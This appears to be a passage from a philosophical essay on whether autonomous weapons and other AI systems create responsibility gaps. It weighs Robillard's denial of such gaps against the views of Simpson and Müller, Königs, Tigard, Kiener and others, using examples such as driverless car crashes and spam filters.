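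Simpson and Müller do think that robots create a gap in blame, which they explain using "tolerance level", a term adapted from engineering. A system's tolerance level is how reliable it ought to be, given its value, the cost of making it safer, the harm its failures would do and who would suffer that harm. Their example is a bridge that ought to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough was better spent elsewhere.

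Simpson and Müller divide up responsibility for robots in the same way. Commanders are to blame if they use a robot outside its specified limits, engineers if they build it badly, and public authorities if they fail to regulate it. If all of them do what they should, the robot may still kill some civilians, and nobody is to blame for those deaths. They also limit the tolerance level an army may set, requiring that robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They compare such robots to a dam that might burst but still leaves the villagers below it less likely to drown.

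This excuse differs from Robillard's, which covers only harm that nobody could have foreseen. Planners who accept a 2% failure rate foresee that some missions will go wrong, even though they don't know which. By Robillard's test, the resulting deaths are probably not accidents. Simpson and Müller could still say that nobody is to blame for them, because the risk was justified.

Simpson and Müller add that someone can be responsible without being blameworthy. Mefloquine, a malaria drug, causes hallucinations in some patients. The company that sells it knows this and may owe those patients compensation, but Simpson and Müller do not blame the company if the drug is reliable enough and worth having. This is close to what Himmelreich says about the rescue commander. Robillard could use the distinction to maintain that someone is responsible for every foreseeable death, but he would have to admit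 that this responsibility often would not justify putting anyone on trial.

The drug example also shows why it can be hard to classify a single death. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is less safe than it should be, because that depends on how many other people took it without harm. Likewise, if a weapon is allowed to go wrong in 2% of missions, one wrongful strike is very weak evidence that it fails more often than that. Six failures in a hundred missions would be suspicious, since a weapon with a true failure rate of 2% would fail at least that often only about 1.5% of the time.

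If investigators found that the weapon was less reliable than it should have been, Simpson and Müller would blame a user, an engineer or a regulator, unless they all had an excuse. When a bridge falls in ordinary weather, investigators can usually find a cause, such as the sand in the concrete. But a weapon that learns could pass every test and then get worse in use, through no fault of anyone who built or approved it. The resulting deaths would belong in a responsibility gap, since the tolerance level was supposed to prevent them. An army could make such cases rarer by testing its weapons regularly after deploying them, so that someone would be at fault for missing a decline. Even then, a weapon might get worse and kill someone before the next test.

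## Does the argument carry over from weapons to AI in general?

Robillard's six steps don't require the machine to be a weapon. If "targeting decisions" is replaced with "decisions", the same steps apply to a driverless car or a spam filter. Robillard makes this extension himself in his 2025 post, where he writes that AI, "weaponized or otherwise", is the collective intentionality of human programmers in physical form, and that responsibility for it works as it does in any other complex joint undertaking.

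In the same post, Robillard denies that any program will ever be conscious. He thinks appeals to deep neural networks or emergence explain consciousness no better than appeals to magic. But he points out that his argument doesn't depend on this denial, since a conscious machine that made real decisions would fall under his other option.

Robillard assumes that an AI system would gain consciousness and responsibility together. A future system might instead resemble a police dog, which has interests but no responsibility. He would then have to give up his claim that a machine that is not an agent has no interests, but he could still hold the system's makers and users responsible for what it did.

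His claim about programmers' intentions is harder to extend to AI that learns. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) describes how developers train a neural network. They set its parameters, which may number in the billions, to random values, then adjust them after each random batch of data to reduce the network's errors. Training could have produced a vast number of different networks, all too complex for people to understand. The developers of a spam filter intend it to catch spam, but nobody intends the particular rule that makes it block a hospital's email. Robillard could reply that nobody intends the blind spots of a large company either. But then the developers are responsible because they should have foreseen the danger, not because the filter carries out their intentions.

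### Careless and careful engineers

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes up this question for autonomous systems of every kind. He is concerned with accountability.

Königs imagines an engineer who designs, programs and operates a highly autonomous vehicle, perhaps a self-driving car or a drone. She works alone, so the problem of many hands does not arise. Once she sends the vehicle out, she cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do, and she has made no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is responsible, however unpredictable the vehicle was, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the harm. She would be even more clearly to blame if she knew the risk was high or wanted someone to get hurt. Königs notes that Robillard's 2018 paper uses a similar scenario, and he names Robillard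 among several authors who had already observed that careless use of such systems is blameworthy.

Königs infers that gaps could arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. This leaves people who believe in gaps with a dilemma. If they say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, their view is extremely implausible. If they admit that it does not, they have to identify some kind of conduct that is blameworthy when it leads a conventional machine to cause harm but blameless when the machine is autonomous. Königs thinks nobody has done so. He concludes only that it is unclear whether and when gaps occur, whereas Robillard denies that there are any.

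Believers in gaps may be able to answer him without finding such conduct. Suppose a taxi company replaces its drivers with well-tested driverless cars, and one of the cars runs a red light and kills a cyclist. A driver who ran the light would probably have been to blame, but the company took every reasonable care, and its conduct is no worse than before. Himmelreich's definition counts this as a gap, because a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that whether the human would have been responsible depends on details the definition leaves open, such as whether the driver had a heart attack. But we can usually fill in the details by imagining an ordinary driver who wasn't paying attention. So there do seem to be cases of the kind Königs asks for, although they may be no reason to bring back the drivers if the cars kill fewer people.

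Königs himself doubts that gaps would matter much. One common worry is that people will stop taking care if it would be unfair to blame them, punish them or make them pay. He replies that careless people could still face all three, because gaps arise only when people have taken care. This partly answers Robillard's fear that talk of gaps lets engineers escape responsibility, since on Königs's account a gap cannot excuse carelessness. Robillard could still say that engineers judge their own care poorly, and that those who expect gaps will be quicker to decide that they did enough.

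### Does Robillard deny gaps or call them harmless?

Königs lists Robillard among those who deny that responsibility gaps arise, but also credits him with noting that gaps might not be a problem. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) groups Robillard with Himmelreich and Königs among those who argue or assume that gaps exist and are unproblematic.

Robillard's exception for accidents explains why he is on both lists. If a responsibility gap is any harm for which nobody is responsible, he believes in harmless gaps, as Gogoshin says. On Königs's definition, though, autonomy must be the reason nobody is responsible, and Robillard thinks these accidents are no different from other equipment failures. Königs's list is therefore the better guide to what Robillard means to claim. But if Matthias is right that some of these accidents happen *because* the machine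 learns, Robillard has conceded that there are gaps and called them harmless.

Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible and that gaps do arise, but denies that AI makes our moral situation new or much worse. Gogoshin argues that our practices of blame were already flawed, and that their value does not depend on anyone deserving blame. They are valuable because they encourage responsible behaviour and lead people to take responsibility for what they do. Gogoshin also thinks the moral problems of AI have more to do with the people and agendas behind it than with its being opaque or hard to control. Robillard would agree about the people, but he relies on the practice of blame that Gogoshin distrusts.

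Gogoshin's survey of that practice includes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain more control and become less likely to have accidents in future. A developer who takes responsibility for an AI system's unforeseeable error and looks for its cause, rather than dismissing it as an accident, may make the next such error foreseeable.

### Which errors can developers foresee?

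Robillard's exception covers only harms that nobody could have foreseen, and Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that we cannot tell which harms those are for neural networks because of how developers train them. In one of their examples, a spam filter blocks an email containing the positive HIV test result of your only child, who then dies without treatment. If we cannot tell which of the filter's errors were foreseeable, they think, the developers would have to be responsible for all of them or for none. If they are responsible for none, Robillard's exception covers every error a neural network makes.

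Søgaard and Stamatiou nevertheless deny that technology creates a gap, because they think we are no better at telling which consequences of our own actions were foreseeable. In their view, the problem is the ordinary notion of responsibility. Robillard would probably not welcome this support, because he wants to ask what developers should have known, just as we already ask of office workers. If Søgaard and Stamatiou are right, that question has no good answer in either case.

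But their argument relies on counting an event as foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable in the circumstances. By that standard, a drunk driver's crash is usually unforeseeable, since most drunk drivers get home safely. For negligence, the risk need only have been serious enough to call for precautions. Developers can also foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance of it. If a filter wrongly blocks one genuine email in 10,000 and handles a million genuine emails a day, it will block about a hundred a day, some of them very important. Its developers should therefore give users a way to find blocked messages. Many civilian AI systems work on this scale and few weapons do, so Robillard's exception should excuse less of the harm that civilian systems cause.

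### Holding a machine responsible

Robillard holds that only a genuine agent can be responsible for anything. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap, but he argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can include new kinds of technology.

Part of his case is a dilemma, which John Danaher summarises in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace responsibility to people, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, so again there is no gap. This is close to Robillard's argument with its exception for accidents. Someone who believes in gaps can answer both arguments by saying that the demand is reasonable and the problem is that nobody can meet it.

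Tigard also thinks that some of our practices can be directed at machines. When accountability seems to be missing, he suggests, we can look back to the designers, programmers or users, or adopt "forward-looking aims in our interactions with technology". Debugging a faulty system would be an example. He adds that implicit biases often leave people unable to give adequate reasons for their decisions too, yet we still demand answers from them. *Find the Gap* (2024), which defends a related view, notes that Tigard accepts that machines cannot answer for themselves as moral agents. It criticises him for not clearly explaining what justifies our practices, and proposes that they are justified because they help people become more responsible. That is a good reason to blame a developer, who can learn to take more care, but not a spam filter.

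In a separate paper, *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard uses contemporary theories of responsibility to show how we might hold AI systems responsible. He admits in one note that this differs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to natural moral agents, and says in another that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. Robillard, whom neither paper's abstract mentions, could accept most of this and say that we are merely correcting the machine. In that case, he and Tigard disagree partly about what to call "responsibility".

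Oimann and Tollon think there is a deeper disagreement here about whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they knew and controlled, and feelings like resentment are at best a good guide to those facts. On the other view, which many philosophers find in P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", people are responsible because of our practice of holding them responsible. Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow and Himmelreich on the first side and Tigard on the second. They do not discuss Robillard, but he seems to belong with Sparrow, since he defines a genuine agent by what it can do. He and Sparrow therefore share an idea of what responsibility is but disagree about who has it. He and Tigard both deny that there is a gap, but their reasons do little to support each other.

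An obvious difficulty for the second view is that small children would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them. Its defenders usually answer that the reaction must also be fitting. Oimann and Tollon argue that experiments in which people blame robots are especially awkward for Tigard, who would have to seriously consider whether we should blame the robots. Robillard can dismiss those reactions as mistakes if his account of a genuine agent is right.

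### Too many people to question

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap. By responsibility he means answerability. On his account, you are answerable for a harm, even if you were not at fault, when you caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he took care.

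Kiener then imagines a driverless car that runs on software written by Carol, an engineer. The car speeds up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable, along with any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. But nobody has the means to question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that some of them could solve this problem by volunteering to take responsibility.

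Kiener does not cite Robillard, but his account would improve Robillard's argument. It would narrow the exception for accidents, since people can owe an explanation for a harm that none of them could have foreseen. It would also replace the awkward appeal to strict liability, because on Kiener's account people who took due care can say so and escape blame. It also helps with the case of the hundred officers who all took the same risk. Only the officer whose mission ended in a massacre contributed to that massacre, so the other 99 are not answerable for it.

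"There is no gap" now means much less, because Sparrow was looking for someone to put on trial, not just someone to question. Kiener replies that once we have a fair system for demanding answers, people who believe in gaps must explain why we would also need blame when nobody turns out to be at fault. This reply is fairly convincing for a car crash, but less so for the killing of prisoners.

### What is different about weapons

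Sparrow's premise about just war has no obvious equivalent for civilian AI. Medicines and lifts sometimes hurt people through nobody's fault, and few people think it is wrong to use them. Königs considers a civilian version of the premise, that it is disrespectful to harm people if nobody is responsible. He replies that we can show respect in other ways, above all by avoiding the harm, and that what counts as disrespect is partly a convention we could change. These replies are more persuasive for a factory robot than for a weapon, which people send out to kill. The argument Robillard set out to refute is therefore weaker outside war, so it matters less there whether his refutation works.

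Robillard's own claim that responsibility falls back on people is harder to apply to civilian AI. An army has a chain of command, so we can usually find out who ordered a mission and who approved the weapon. The army is also a single institution that can test the weapon, train its users and discipline them. With civilian AI, one company may train a model, another may build a product with it, and millions of untrained customers may use the product. Carol and Dan had no common plan and may never have met, so it is hard to treat them as part of one institution with blind spots. Robillard could drop the comparison with an institution and ask whether each person was negligent, as Königs does with his engineer. But if Carol and Dan were both careful, he would have to call the crash an accident.

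Kiener mentions a real case in which Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. He does not connect it to Robillard, but the argument is easy to apply. Alexa is not a genuine agent, so we should ask what people at Amazon knew or should have known. Anyone who builds an assistant that talks to children can foresee that it may eventually tell a child to do something dangerous. If Amazon had no safeguard against this, it was careless, and neither Robillard nor Königs would see a responsibility gap. If it had good safeguards and Alexa still gave this answer, Robillard might call it an accident, while Kiener would say that the engineers still owed the family an explanation. One difference from the weapons case is that nobody ordered Alexa to say it, and the closest counterpart to a commanding officer may be the parent who plugged it in.
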